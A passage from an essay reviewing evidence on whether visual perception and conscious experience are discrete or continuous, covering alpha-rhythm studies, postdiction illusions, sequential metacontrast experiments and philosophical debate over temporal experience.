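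Separate reversals rule out frames that cover the whole visual field, but not frames that cover only part of it. VanRullen argued this in reply, with evidence that the illusion tends to affect one object at a time, as it would if attention sampled objects. Kline and Eagleman then showed in 2008 that two patterns moving at right angles through the same place often reverse separately too. They also got reversals with irregular patterns, which shouldn't appear to move backward when sampled. On this evidence, the rivalry account seems better to me than the sampling account, mainly because of the irregular patterns. It also explains why the illusion comes and goes, whereas sampling at a fixed rate should produce it steadily.

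### Sensitivity rises and falls

In 2009 two groups, one led by Niko Busch and the other by Kyle Mathewson, reported that the phase of alpha just before a faint flash predicted whether people would detect it. These results founded the claim that sensitivity varies with the rhythm, but later findings are mixed. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, cite six later studies that found similar effects on detection and seven that did not, plus two that found no effect on response times. Some of the most suggestive support is that alpha phase also affects whether a weak magnetic pulse to the visual cortex makes people see a spot of light, called a phosphene.

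Most of these experiments measured only how often people detected a flash that was always there. People might say "yes" more often at one phase because they see better then, or because they are more willing to say yes. To tell these apart, Pilipenko and colleagues recorded six observers for 6,020 trials each. Every trial showed a patch of visual noise for 8 ms, and half of the trials included faint stripes in the noise. The researchers counted both hits and false alarms to calculate a measure of sensitivity called d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell the two kinds of trial apart and increases as they get better at it.

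Sensitivity varied with alpha phase during the last 220 ms before the patch, but the observers' readiness to say yes did not. Sensitivity (d′) averaged 1.54 and differed by about 0.21 between the best and worst phases. For an unbiased observer, that is roughly the difference between 79% and 76% correct. False alarms were least common at the phase where hits were most common. If the good phase amplified everything that reached the visual system, false alarms should have risen along with hits, so Pilipenko and colleagues conclude that the brain's own random activity falls at that phase. In line with this, observers who saw the same patch twice answered more consistently when both showings fell in the good half of the cycle.

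The study had only six observers, its main result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and only three of the six showed the effect individually. But the probability of three out of six showing it by chance is about 0.2%, and each observer supplied far more data than usual.

The same pattern appears in brain signals when people don't have to report anything about the stimulus. Deodato and Melcher (2026), in *Phase-dependent EEG decoding of continuous visual stimuli*, had 22 people look at a striped patch for two seconds while they waited for an unrelated flash and tone. A computer program then used the EEG to classify the stripes as wide or narrow. During the second half of the viewing period, its accuracy varied with alpha phase, rising and falling in a smooth curve with a single peak, by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

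Each person had a different best phase, and at one electrode the best beat the worst by 6.1 points on average. That figure probably overstates the effect, since the best and worst of 18 phases would differ somewhat even in random data. At the worst phases, the program did no worse than when it sampled the EEG at random. The effect also held for the width of the stripes but not for their tilt. Still, it means that the rhythm keeps affecting visual processing long after a picture appears, though Deodato and Melcher state that this does not imply frame-like snapshots.

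### Do people with faster rhythms see finer timing?

Alpha speed differs from person to person, and each person's speed is fairly stable over time. In 1967, Alfred Kristofferson, who proposed the 50 ms attention clock, used these differences in an experiment where a light and a sound ended at slightly different times. People with shorter alpha cycles could detect smaller mismatches, with a correlation of 0.64 among 8 people and 0.74 among 13.

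Jason Samaha and Bradley Postle revived the idea in 2015 with a careful version of the two-flash test. Half the trials had a single flash that lasted as long as the two flashes and the gap between them, so people couldn't judge by total duration. People with faster alpha needed a shorter gap to tell two flashes from one, with a correlation of about 0.5. Each person also did better on trials when their alpha was faster.

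In the same year Roberto Cecere, Geraint Rees and Vincenzo Romei used an illusion in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. Among 22 people, those with slower alpha rhythms still saw the extra flash with the beeps further apart (a correlation of 0.70). The researchers then passed a weak alternating current through the scalp. A current slower than the person's own rhythm widened the window of time between beeps that produced the illusion, and a faster one narrowed it. This suggests that changing the rhythm changes the window, which a correlation alone would not show.

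Samaha and Romei (2024) combined 27 experiments of this kind in *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*. The average correlation was 0.46 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.53), and every experiment found a correlation in the predicted direction. Many experiments reported several correlations from the same people, for example from different electrodes. Pooling all 75 correlations, which gives extra weight to the negative studies, lowered the average to 0.31. Differences in alpha speed therefore statistically account for roughly 10 to 20% of the variation between people. Samaha and Romei saw some signs of publication bias, but calculated that it would take 252 unpublished studies with no effect to make the correlation negligible.

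That calculation is less reassuring than it sounds because it accounts for unpublished studies but not for the choices researchers make within published ones. Schoffelen, Pesci and Noppeney (2024), in *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception*, found that those choices varied widely between studies and that many of the designs were ambiguous. They call for consistent methods and experiments that change alpha speed and measure the result. Researchers on both sides have a stake in this dispute, since Samaha and Romei ran several of the positive studies and Noppeney ran the best-known negative one.

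Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding within and across the senses*, tested 20 people over several days on two-flash tasks with no beep, one beep or two. Alpha speed did not predict performance, either between people or from trial to trial. Samaha and Romei respond that 20 people are too few. That is a reasonable objection to the result between people, because if the true correlation is 0.46, a study of that size would fail to detect it nearly half the time. It is a weaker objection to the trial-by-trial result, which rests on many trials from each person.

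In *Individual peak alpha frequency correlates with visual temporal resolution*, Haarlem, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) repeated Samaha and Postle's experiment and replicated some of it. They added a flicker fusion test, which should show the same link if alpha speed sets the resolution of vision in general, but they found no link. In a preprint of the work, *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution*, they acknowledge that the relationship may be very small. Three of the studies in the meta-analysis linked alpha to flicker fusion, but those studies mixed healthy people with patients whose liver disease slows alpha and lowers the flicker threshold, so the disease could account for the correlation.

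### Better timing, or better vision?

Even a solid correlation with resolution wouldn't show that one alpha cycle is one integration window. People with faster alpha may simply see better.

Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, found signs that faster alpha is linked to better vision for reasons other than separating events in time. They reanalysed data from 79 healthy people and 121 patients with schizophrenia, who tend to have slower alpha. Participants saw two short vertical lines, one above the other, and said whether the lower one was shifted to the left or right. On some trials a mask (a grid of lines) appeared 30 or 150 ms after the first lines did. People with faster alpha did better at both intervals, and also when there was no mask. If alpha speed mattered only because it decides which events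 share a cycle, it should have helped only at 30 ms, when the lines and mask may share one, because at 150 ms they are too far apart.

*Alpha frequency shapes perceptual sensitivity by modulating optimal phase likelihood* (Romei and Tarasi, 2026) reports a similar result from a task without any timing judgement. The researchers tested 125 people and analysed data from 116. A checkerboard appeared for 59 ms and participants said whether it contained faint grey circles, which it did half the time. The researchers sorted each person's trials by alpha speed just before the checkerboard. People were right on 76% of trials in the fastest third and 72% in the slowest, and their sensitivity (d′) was 1.65 against 1.46, with no clear change in their readiness to say yes. On average, though, alpha ran at 11.35 Hz before correct answers and 11.30 Hz before errors, a difference of 0.4 ms per cycle, so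 alpha speed predicts very little about any single trial.

Romei and Tarasi suggest that a faster rhythm is more likely to reach a favourable phase while the picture is on the screen, because it passes through more of its cycle in that time. In 59 ms, a 10 Hz rhythm covers 59% of a cycle and a 12 Hz rhythm covers 71%. They present their result as support for discrete sampling, but this mechanism would work just as well if perception were continuous, because it requires only that some phases favour perception more than others.

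In the two-flash test, a person who misses one flash will report one flash even if nothing merged. Marsicano and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Alpha oscillations and aperiodic neural dynamics jointly predict visual temporal resolution*. They had 83 people watch two patches of stripes, tilted in opposite directions, alternate in the same place for about a second. The patches looked like a single plaid when they alternated quickly and like two patterns taking turns when they alternated slowly. The threshold between the two averaged about 78 ms and was shorter in people with faster resting alpha. The slope of the background EEG activity, which the researchers treat as an index of neural noise, separately predicted the threshold.

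The changeover also depended on the previous trial. It came at 86 ms when the person had just seen a plaid and at 69 ms when they had just seen two patterns. A person's resting alpha rhythm stays much the same from one trial to the next, so it can't explain this 17 ms shift, but a habit of repeating the last answer might.

Reviewers for *eLife* found the link between alpha and the changeover convincing but questioned what it meant. The researchers had recorded EEG only at rest, not during the task, yet they sometimes wrote as if slow alpha caused the brain to compensate. Some of the alternation rates also fell inside the alpha range, so the results may partly reflect how well the display matched each person's rhythm. The researchers replied that they had set out to study stable differences between people, and they agreed to soften their wording.

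If people measured time by counting alpha cycles, those with faster alpha should judge the same interval to be longer. Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*. They asked 55 people to estimate how long a dot stayed on the screen, from about a third of a second to just over a second, and to say which of two dots lasted longer. People with faster alpha gave more consistent estimates and were better at telling durations apart, but their estimates weren't longer on average. This counts against a simple clock made of alpha cycles but doesn't rule one out, because the participants had practised with feedback and could have learned to allow for the speed of their own clock. Three earlier studies, with 15 to 24 people each, had given conflicting results about whether alpha affects the average estimate or its consistency,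 but a more recent one with 50 people found the same pattern as this one.

In the model described earlier, vision registers a moving object only at its last position in each moment, so longer moments should produce larger motion illusions. Cottier, Turner and colleagues (2025, *No Evidence That Resting-State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism*) measured eight motion illusions in 61 people and recorded their resting alpha, usually on another day. After correction for the number of tests, alpha speed did not correlate with any of the eight illusions.

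This null result shows that alpha isn't the reason people differ so much in these illusions, but it leaves open whether alpha sets the length of the moments. Alpha speed varied by only about 8% from person to person (a standard deviation of 0.83 Hz around 10.34 Hz), while the standard deviation of the flash-lag illusion was larger than its average. Even if the illusion grew in proportion to the alpha cycle, the correlation would be only about 0.06, too small to detect in a group this size. Under the same model, the moments also cause the Fröhlich illusion, in which a moving object seems to start further along its path than it did. In an earlier study by Cottier's group, the two illusions had a correlation of only about 0.1, so differences in moment length can't explain much of the variation in either of them.

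### What would show that experience comes in frames

VanRullen and Samson Chota argue for what they call a "hard" version of discrete perception, in which brain rhythms affect perceived time as well as sensitivity. In *Visual Entrainment at 10 Hz Causes Periodic Modulation of the Flash Lag Illusion*, they had people watch a ring that flickered ten times a second, and found that the size of the flash-lag illusion rose and fell at the same rate. They had checked that the ring's brightness couldn't explain this. The flicker imposed a 10 Hz rhythm on the visual system, so the experiment shows that such a rhythm can affect the illusion, but it is less clear that the brain's own rhythms do the same. Chota and VanRullen note that the reported effects of phase are often very small.

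To show that perception comes in frames, an experiment would need to show that the phase of a brain rhythm decides which events people group together when they can see all of the events equally well. Varela's experiment tested this, but it has the worst replication record. *Prestimulus Alpha Phase Modulates Visual Temporal Integration* (Johannknecht, Schnitzler and Lange, 2024) came closer than most. People had to combine two displays to find a missing object, and the phase of their brain rhythms differed between successful and failed trials. But the difference appeared 500 to 800 ms before the displays did, and across a broad band from 6 to 20 Hz. If alpha cycles were frames, phase should matter most when the displays appear.

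In a few cases, people do seem to see the rhythm. A still, high-contrast pattern of spokes can appear to flicker when viewed out of the corner of the eye, and in 2013 Rodika Sokoliuk and VanRullen found that the rate of the flicker correlated at about 0.8 with the person's alpha speed. That is good evidence that a brain rhythm can show up in experience. It doesn't show that experience comes in frames, since people could also report flicker if the picture pulsed smoothly. And a steady picture ordinarily looks steady, even though the brain's signals about it get clearer and fainter ten times a second.

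The data therefore support rhythmic changes in sensitivity, though the changes are small and some laboratories can't find them. They also support a modest link between alpha speed and temporal resolution, which may be part of a wider link between fast alpha and good vision. They don't show that experience comes in frames. Even if alpha did mark the edges of visual frames, it wouldn't provide a single instant between frames at which to stop a whole brain. Areas that handle touch and movement have their own similar rhythm, called mu, which weakens when a person moves or feels something, not simply when they look.

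## Do percepts that depend on later events show that awareness is discrete?

Herzog and colleagues base their case for discrete experience mainly on postdiction, in which a later event influences how a person consciously perceives an earlier one. Their case doesn't depend on brain rhythms or on frames of a fixed length. If a later event can change how an earlier one looks, the percept of the earlier one can't have been finished when the later one arrived. The dispute is over whether this delay also means that awareness comes in steps.

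### Percepts that need the future

The best-known example is the colour phi illusion, which Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau described in 1976. They flashed a coloured disk for 150 ms, left the screen blank for 50 ms, and then flashed a disk of another colour a short distance away for 150 ms. People saw a single disk move across the gap and abruptly change colour about halfway, for example from red to green. But until the green disk appeared, nothing on the screen indicated which way the red one would seem to move or what colour it would become. The percept of the colour change therefore can't have been complete before signals from the green disk reached the brain.

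The cutaneous rabbit is a similar illusion of touch. In 1972 Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick gave people a quick series of taps, first at the wrist and then near the elbow. People felt the taps hop up the arm like a small rabbit, including at places where nothing had touched them. The taps they felt partway up the arm depended on the later taps near the elbow.

Herzog and colleagues add an example from speech. In "the mouse was broken" and "the mouse was dead", the last word determines whether the mouse is a device or an animal, yet listeners don't notice themselves changing their minds. This is weaker evidence because a listener can hear the sound of "mouse" at once and settle its meaning later.

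In the illusions too, only the part of a percept that depends on the later event has to wait for it. The perceived movement and change of colour can't be complete before the second disk appears, but the viewer could be aware of the red disk before then.

### Lines that merge

When two stimuli follow each other very quickly in the same place, people often see a mixture of the two. A red disk followed at once by a green one looks like a single yellow disk. Vision researchers call this feature fusion. Much of the work by Herzog's group uses a vertical line broken in the middle, with its lower half shifted slightly to the left or right. This shift is called the offset. If a line with a left offset appears for 30 ms and one with a right offset then replaces it for 30 ms, people see one line whose offset combines the two.

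In 2009 Frank Scharnowski and colleagues tested how long this merging could still be altered. They first adjusted the offsets until people's answers matched the first line on half the trials and the second line on the other half. They then applied a magnetic pulse through the skull, over the visual cortex, at various times after the lines appeared. Depending on its timing, the pulse shifted people's answers towards the first line or the second. Herzog and colleagues report that it could still shift them about 400 ms after the lines. Two other accounts from the same group put the limit at 420 ms (*Invisibility and interpretation*, 2014) and 360 ms. The lines lasted 60 ms, so the result could be changed for six or seven times as long.

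Herzog and colleagues conclude that the conscious percept in this experiment can't occur before 400 ms. That follows if the pulse acted on a percept that was still forming. But people answered only after the stimuli and the pulse were over, so a pulse that altered the memory of an already conscious percept would have changed their answers in the same way.

### Step by step through sequential metacontrast

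The most detailed evidence comes from a display called sequential metacontrast. It builds on a simpler effect, metacontrast masking, in which one stimulus hides another that came before it. *Grouping based feature attribution in metacontrast masking* (Otto, 2008) describes the basic case. If a single line is followed about 50 ms later by a line on each side of it, people see only the two outer lines. If all three appear together, or the outer lines come more than 150 ms later, the central line is clearly visible.

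Sequential metacontrast is another example. A central line appears for 20 ms, then a pair of lines, one on either side of it, then another pair further out, and so on, with a new pair every 40 ms. People see two streams of lines spreading outwards from the middle and don't see the central line at all. If the central line has an offset and all the others are straight, the lines in the streams look offset too.

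Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, used this display to measure how long the merging lasts. Ten people attended to one of the streams and said whether its lines were offset to the left or right. The researchers adjusted the size of the offsets for each person so that a single offset anywhere in the stream produced about 75% correct answers. They then gave the central line one offset and a later line the opposite one. When the later line came 290 or 450 ms after the central line, the offsets cancelled, and about half of people's answers matched the central line. At 570 ms, only about a quarter did, which means people were reporting the later line by itself.

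Next, the researchers explained the display to the same people and asked them to report the first offset and ignore the other. Nobody could do it at 290 ms, but about half could at 450 ms. So the merging is involuntary for at least 290 ms and, in some people, for as long as 450 ms.

A sliding window that joins any two offsets close enough in time could still explain this. To test that, the researchers put opposite offsets 160 ms apart at different points in the sequence. When the offsets came 50 and 210 ms after the start, they merged, and people couldn't report them separately. When they came 330 and 490 ms after the start, the same people could report each one. A sliding window should have treated the two cases alike, because the interval was the same. VanRullen and Koch proposed this difference as the mark of discrete perception in 2003, and studies of brain rhythms have had trouble finding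 it.

Another experiment showed the same effect with three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 ms. The first two merged despite being 330 ms apart, but the third stayed separate from the second, which came only 160 ms before it. In a longer sequence of 830 ms, three offsets before 450 ms merged with one another, as did three after it, but the two groups stayed separate. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that one window opens with the first line and closes after about 450 ms, and that a second then begins.

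The samples were small, with 8 to 10 people analysed in each experiment. In the experiment with three offsets, the researchers dropped two of the eleven participants because their results didn't show merging before 450 ms and separation after it, a pattern the test depended on. Dropping them was reasonable for testing the third offset, but their results mean the boundary near 450 ms isn't universal. The effects are large, though, and the pattern appeared again in several control experiments.

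The researchers also built a model of the process. Each line has its own memory store, which fills while the line is on the screen:

dE/dt = −E/τ + s

E is the evidence in the store, and s is +1 for an offset in one direction, −1 for the other and 0 for a straight line. The constant τ, set at 0.3 seconds, controls how quickly the evidence leaks away. An offset line shown for 20 ms leaves about +0.019 or −0.019 in its store, which then closes and keeps that value. At the end of the window, the model adds up all the stores and sends the total, with some random noise, to a decision stage. Two opposite offsets add up to zero, so the model's response is random.

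The model reproduces the results of all four experiments with nearly the same settings. But the researchers chose the length of the window themselves, 425 ms for most people and 475 ms for those who merged offsets for longer. So the model shows that a process with closed windows would produce these answers. It doesn't explain why the windows close when they do, or show that people become aware only after they close.

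### What changes the window and what leaves it alone

If the visual system simply gathered evidence until it had enough, merging should last longer when the evidence is weak or late. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) tested this in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence* by replacing one large offset at the start with three small ones spread over the first seven lines. This did not change how long merging lasted. Merging did last longer when they added two more lines with opposite offsets, which cancelled each other but gave the visual system more to process.

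They also showed the lines faster, fitting more of them into the same time. When an opposite offset came 350 ms after the start, people's answers matched it 59% of the time in the fast sequence and 57% in the normal one, so it merged almost as fully in the fast sequence. That offset was on the 13th line after the centre in the fast sequence. In the normal sequence, an offset on the 13th line came much later, and people's answers matched it 72% of the time. The window therefore depends on time, not on the number of lines.

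In 2024 Vogelsang and colleagues tried to interrupt the window. A large ring shown during the sequence had no effect on merging, and the group had already found that eye movements don't interrupt it either. Leaving out three successive lines of the attended stream stopped offsets before the gap from merging with those after it, but didn't seem to start a new window. If it had, the offsets at 330 and 490 ms would have fallen into the same new window and cancelled, yet people could still report the last one. The researchers therefore distinguish the processing window from the merging that happens within it. For example, two cars going in different directions could be processed in the same window without their colours being mixed.

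A third test casts some doubt on the idea that each moment covers the whole of experience. The researchers flashed a white square 200 ms before the lines began. If the square had opened a 450 ms window for everything on the screen, that window would have closed 250 ms into the sequence, and offsets at 0 and 290 ms would have fallen on opposite sides of the boundary and stayed separate. Instead, they merged as usual. Vogelsang and colleagues had not expected this, and they point out that the square's window might have been much shorter or much longer than 450 ms. Another possibility is that each object opens its own window. A person watching a busy street would then have many windows open at once, with boundaries at different times.

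### What the brain signals show

Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, used EEG to look for the two stages in the brain activity of 18 people aged 18 to 23. The participants watched 271 ms sequences of lines and attended to the stream on the right. In some sequences, every line was straight. In others, a single line was offset, 0, 100 or 200 ms after the start. In the rest, the central line was offset in one direction and a line 100 or 200 ms later was offset in the opposite direction.

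With one offset, people gave the right direction on 70% of trials, wherever in the sequence the offset came. With two opposite offsets, they were right about 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers then trained a computer program to detect from the EEG whether a sequence had contained an offset. It succeeded only from about 200 ms after the offset appeared. The distinguishing activity was strongest at first over the visual areas at the back of the head, then moved to the centre and top of the head (a centro-parietal pattern).

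| Time of the offset | Program detects it from | Activity shifts from back to top | Program tells right answers from wrong from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 240 ms | 360 ms | 480 ms |
| 100 ms | 330 ms | 460 ms | 460 ms |
| 200 ms | 370 ms | 570 ms | 570 ms |

The earlier pattern contained information that people couldn't report. The program could use it to distinguish sequences with two offsets from sequences with one, and even to identify which line had carried the second offset. The later pattern didn't help with either task, but it did distinguish trials where people answered correctly from trials where they answered incorrectly. Menétrey and colleagues conclude that the earlier activity, at the back of the head, reflects unconscious processing of the individual lines, and that the later activity reflects the merged result.

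This is good evidence that the visual system records each line separately before the offsets merge, but weaker evidence about when people become aware of the result. The later pattern resembles a brain response called the P300, which some studies have linked to making a decision about a percept rather than to the percept itself. The P300 often disappears when people see something clearly but don't have to report it. Menétrey and colleagues accept that the later pattern may reflect a decision, and say that neither pattern shows the exact time of awareness. They also can't tell what people saw when there were two offsets. Responses would look like guesses if the line appeared straight, but also if one of the two offsets dominated on each trial. The group has found that alpha activity before the sequence partly predicts which offset people report.

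In all three cases in the table, the shift came 360 to 370 ms after the offset, however late the offset was. A continuous process with a fixed delay would produce this pattern. But if the merged percept formed at the end of a window that opened with the first line, the shift should have come at about the same time in each case. The researchers suggest that the offset itself may open a window, and that a later offset or the end of the sequence may close it early. In the 2019 experiments, however, the window opened with the first line even when that line was straight. The times at which right answers could be distinguished from wrong ones are less regular and fit neither account neatly.

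### What the two-stage model leaves open

Herzog and colleagues explain these findings with their two-stage model, in which fast unconscious processing produces conscious percepts only at certain moments. They argue that the unconscious stage is long because vision has to solve problems that require more information than any single instant contains. In a football match, for example, 22 players keep crossing one another in the flat image on the retina, and countless three-dimensional arrangements could produce the same image. The brain needs time to settle on the most plausible arrangement, and people consciously see only that one.

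In the model, a percept occurs when processing reaches an attractor state, a stable pattern of activity that a network tends to move towards and then stay in. A ball rolling around in a bowl similarly comes to rest at the bottom. Processing takes longer to settle when the problem is hard, so percepts don't come at regular intervals. Some actions, such as jumping back from a danger, can happen before the percept has formed, so a quick reaction doesn't prove that awareness was quick.

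The model doesn't specify how the settled state becomes conscious. That state might send out a signal that makes its contents conscious, or it might itself be the conscious state. The model also doesn't specify whether a percept lasts until the next one or ends sooner, leaving a gap. The comparison with a digital watch suggests that it lasts, but the diagram in the same paper shows gaps. If each percept lasted 10 ms and a new one came every 400 ms, a person would have conscious perception for only 2.5% of the waking day.

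### Could a continuous window do the same?

Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues set out the main objections in *In the interest of saving time* (2018). They accept that perception is postdictive, and argue that all perception has to be, because signals take time to travel through the brain and light and sound from the same event arrive at different times. But a window that moves forward continuously can take later events into account just as well as a window with fixed edges.

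In a model that Rajesh Rao, David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2001, the visual system waits about 100 ms before estimating what was happening at each instant, using signals from before and after that instant. Engineers call this smoothing. In colour phi, the blank between the disks lasts 50 ms, so the second disk has already come on by the time the system estimates what was happening during the blank.

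In their reply, Doerig and colleagues describe what a sliding window would contain as it passes over two disks. At first it contains only an empty screen, so a person should see nothing. It then contains the first disk alone, which should look stationary, then both disks, which should produce movement, and finally the second disk alone, which should again look stationary. But people see one moving disk, with no stationary disk before or after it. A similar argument applies to feature fusion, where a sliding window should show the first line, then a mixture, then the second line, but people see only the mixture.

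This works against a window that simply displays whatever it contains. It works less well against smoothing, which uses the window's contents at any time to estimate a single earlier instant. A smoothing system could estimate that a disk was moving from the start if its delay were long enough. But smoothing with a fixed delay can't easily explain why offsets 160 ms apart merge early in a sequence of lines and stay separate around the 450 ms point. The 2019 experiments, which appeared after Fekete and colleagues wrote, are therefore better evidence for boundaries than colour phi is.

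They also argue that if one brain state represents the disk's whole journey at once, either people don't really experience the disk in different places at different times, or their experience changes while the brain does not. The second option would violate supervenience, the principle that any difference in experience requires a difference in the brain. To avoid both options, a discrete theory would need a separate percept for each stage of the journey. With ten positions in a 350 ms display, that means about 29 percepts a second.

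Fekete and colleagues then argue that the brain can't change state so fast. They used recordings from an awake monkey's visual cortex to predict how the cortex would respond to signals that switch abruptly between two levels. At 2 switches a second the predicted response showed clear steps, but at 20 a second the steps disappeared.

Doerig and colleagues agree that different percepts need different brain states, but they deny that a percept of movement has to consist of a series of states, one for each position. The output of a motion detector can represent the speed and direction of movement without changing. On their view, the experience of motion only seems to extend in time. If they are right, the brain doesn't need 29 percepts a second, and the monkey's cortex could support the 2 a second that suit their model.

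So the disagreement is about whether an experience of movement could be a single unchanging state. Some illusions make this more plausible. After someone has stared at a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to move without seeming to change place. Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, takes this as evidence that the brain can produce a feeling of motion without representing an object in a succession of places. But when people watch ordinary movement, they do seem to see the object in one place after another, and Doerig and colleagues have to say that this is only how it seems. They acknowledge that this brings them close to illusionism, the view that experience doesn't have the special felt qualities it appears to have. Anyone who rejects illusionism has much less reason to accept their answer.

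Fekete and colleagues also observe that experiments show people one event at a time, whereas in ordinary life many things appear and disappear at once. Even if each percept began and ended abruptly, dozens of overlapping percepts starting at different times would be hard to distinguish from a continuous stream. This argument is stronger if each object has its own window, as the flash experiment hints. EEG is also less synchronised in people who are awake than in people under anaesthetic, which counts against one simultaneous update across the whole brain. Doerig and colleagues don't address this objection separately in their reply.

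### A late percept or a rewritten memory?

Everyone in this exchange treats awareness of the illusion as delayed. In *Time and the observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had already questioned whether there is a fact of the matter about when awareness occurs. They compared two explanations of illusions like colour phi. In the one they called Stalinesque, after Stalin's staged trials, the brain holds back the information until the second disk arrives, invents the movement in between, and only then makes the result conscious. In the one they called Orwellian, after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the person is briefly aware of a red disk, a blank and a green disk, and the brain then replaces the memory of this with a memory of one moving disk.

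Both explanations predict that people will say they saw one disk move and change colour. Both can also be consistent with the same timing for when each piece of information reaches each part of the brain. People can't tell which is right by thinking back, because they would have the same memory either way. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that there is no real difference between the two. They thought we imagine a difference because we picture a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience, so that each event either has or hasn't reached that place. In their Multiple Drafts model, many parts of the brain interpret events at different times, and no single point in this process marks when a content becomes conscious.

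If they are right, the magnetic pulses and merging lines can't show that awareness begins at 400 ms, because at that scale it has no exact starting time. This would equally undermine the claim that percepts occur at discrete moments and the claim that an unbroken stream of awareness runs 100 ms behind events.

Their argument is strongest where people's reports are the only evidence. Arstila thinks they went too far in saying that experiments can't show whether people see a line before metacontrast hides it, and cites later work on masking. Dennett also doubted that the brain fills in the movement between two flashes. Against this, Arstila cites brain imaging that found activity in the primary visual cortex along the illusory path, and experiments in which apparent motion hid other stimuli along its path, much as real motion does. These results make it likely that the brain constructs the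 missing movement, but they don't show whether it does so before or after the person is aware of the blank.

Several other explanations need no long delay and no separate moments. The philosopher Rick Grush proposes that each experience covers a short stretch of time and overlaps with the next. A person might experience the screen as blank at one instant. An instant later, with the second disk registered, the person would have a new experience that represents the same stretch of time as containing a moving disk. This resembles the Orwellian account, but the brain revises the experience of the recent past and not only the memory.

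Arstila proposes a simpler explanation. Signals about motion can reach V5, a motion area of the brain, without first passing through the primary visual cortex, and V5 can influence that cortex about 20 ms later. The brain could therefore finish processing the movement before it finishes processing the second disk, and the person would experience the movement first. This accounts for why apparent motion seems to come before the second flash, but it doesn't yet explain why the colour should change halfway. A lead of a few tens of milliseconds also wouldn't explain offsets that merge over 290 ms or more.

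### Looking at something that stays the same

Postdiction experiments use brief flashes and sudden changes, but Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, studied what happens when people keep looking at a picture. Ten patients, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain as part of their epilepsy treatment, saw pictures of faces, watches, animals and other objects for 300 to 1,500 ms. They pressed a button only for rare target pictures, and the researchers left those trials out, so the signals they analysed had nothing to do with reporting.

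The electrical response was strong when a picture appeared and had fallen by about 80% after 800 to 900 ms. Yet the pattern across electrodes in the visual areas still showed what kind of picture it was. A program trained on the first response could tell a face from a watch for as long as the picture stayed on the screen, plus a few hundred milliseconds. In the frontal and parietal areas, information about the picture was present only from about 150 to 600 ms after it appeared, however long it stayed on the screen.

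Vishne and colleagues conclude that experience may depend on the steady activity in the visual areas if it is continuous, and on the brief activity further forward in the brain if it consists of discrete updates. Their data don't show which is true. While the picture stays the same, a percept that the brain renews continuously would look the same as one that it holds unchanged.

The study does make it harder to accept the version of the two-stage model in which a percept occurs for a moment and nothing follows. If that version were right, the steady activity in the visual areas would have to be unconscious for almost the whole time that someone is looking at a face. If frontal activity is also what makes a percept conscious, we would expect a series of brief frontal bursts during a 1,500 ms picture, one for each new percept. The researchers found only one, but their analysis across trials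 could have missed later bursts if the timing varied from trial to trial. There were also fewer electrodes over the frontal areas than over the visual ones.

### Delay without steps

In a 2020 interview quoted in Technology Networks' *Is Consciousness Continuous or Discrete?*, Herzog summed up the argument from postdiction by saying that change "can only be perceived after it has happened." That is true, but it is an argument that awareness is delayed, not that it is discrete. Some radio stations broadcast live programmes several seconds late so that a producer can remove swear words. What listeners hear at each instant depends on what the producer heard later, but the programme still runs without a break.

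Herzog and colleagues show the same confusion when they claim that the magnetic pulse experiment means a percept lasts at least 400 ms. The experiment concerns how long the brain takes to settle on a percept, not how long the percept then lasts. A letter that takes three days to arrive doesn't take three days to read, and letters posted every hour still arrive every hour even if each takes three days.

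The boundaries in the sequences of lines are a better argument for discrete awareness, because delay alone doesn't produce them. But they are boundaries in how the brain combines information, and experience need not share them. A tank filled one bucket at a time can supply a tap that runs steadily. Discrete windows imply discrete experience only if nothing in a window becomes conscious until the window closes, and then everything in it becomes conscious at once. This is plausible for the offset, since people can't report its separate parts. Nobody has tested it for the rest of the display, including the spread of lines across the screen, because participants only chose between left and right.

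White doubted that it was clear what evidence would demonstrate discrete frames. Researchers could at least test how widely the windows apply by running two sequences of lines on different parts of the screen, starting one 200 ms after the other, and asking people to report offsets in each. Both sequences should divide at the same time if perception has a single series of moments, but the second should divide about 200 ms after the first if each object opens its own window.

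## Could a series of separate moments seem continuous?

Even if the brain delivers its results to awareness one at a time, experience seems continuous. When someone plays a scale on the piano, we hear each note give way to the next, and a note held on a violin seems to carry on without a break. Anyone who thinks experience comes in separate moments has to explain why it seems continuous.

William James wrote that a succession of feelings "is not a feeling of succession". Barry Dainton, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, illustrates the difference with five people standing in line beside a tennis match with their eyes closed. Each in turn opens their eyes for an instant. Together they get five glimpses of the game, in the right order, but nobody sees the ball move. If one person's experience consisted of five such glimpses, it's unclear what would turn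 them into an experience of movement.

One person can notice the same difference by looking at a clock. Hoerl points out in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception* that we can see the second hand moving, but we only find out that the hour hand has moved by noticing that it is no longer where it was.

### Two principles that can't both hold

In 1984 the philosopher Izchak Miller identified two principles behind much of the disagreement. Suppose a pianist plays the notes C, D and E, each lasting a quarter of a second.

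The principle of presentational concurrence is that an experience lasts as long as what it presents. If the notes C and D together last half a second, hearing them takes half a second, and the person hears C first. The principle of simultaneous awareness is that a person can be aware of a succession only if they are aware of all of it at one moment. The psychologist Volkmann, whom James quoted with approval, reasoned that if one idea simply replaces another, the person has had two ideas but no idea of one following the other.

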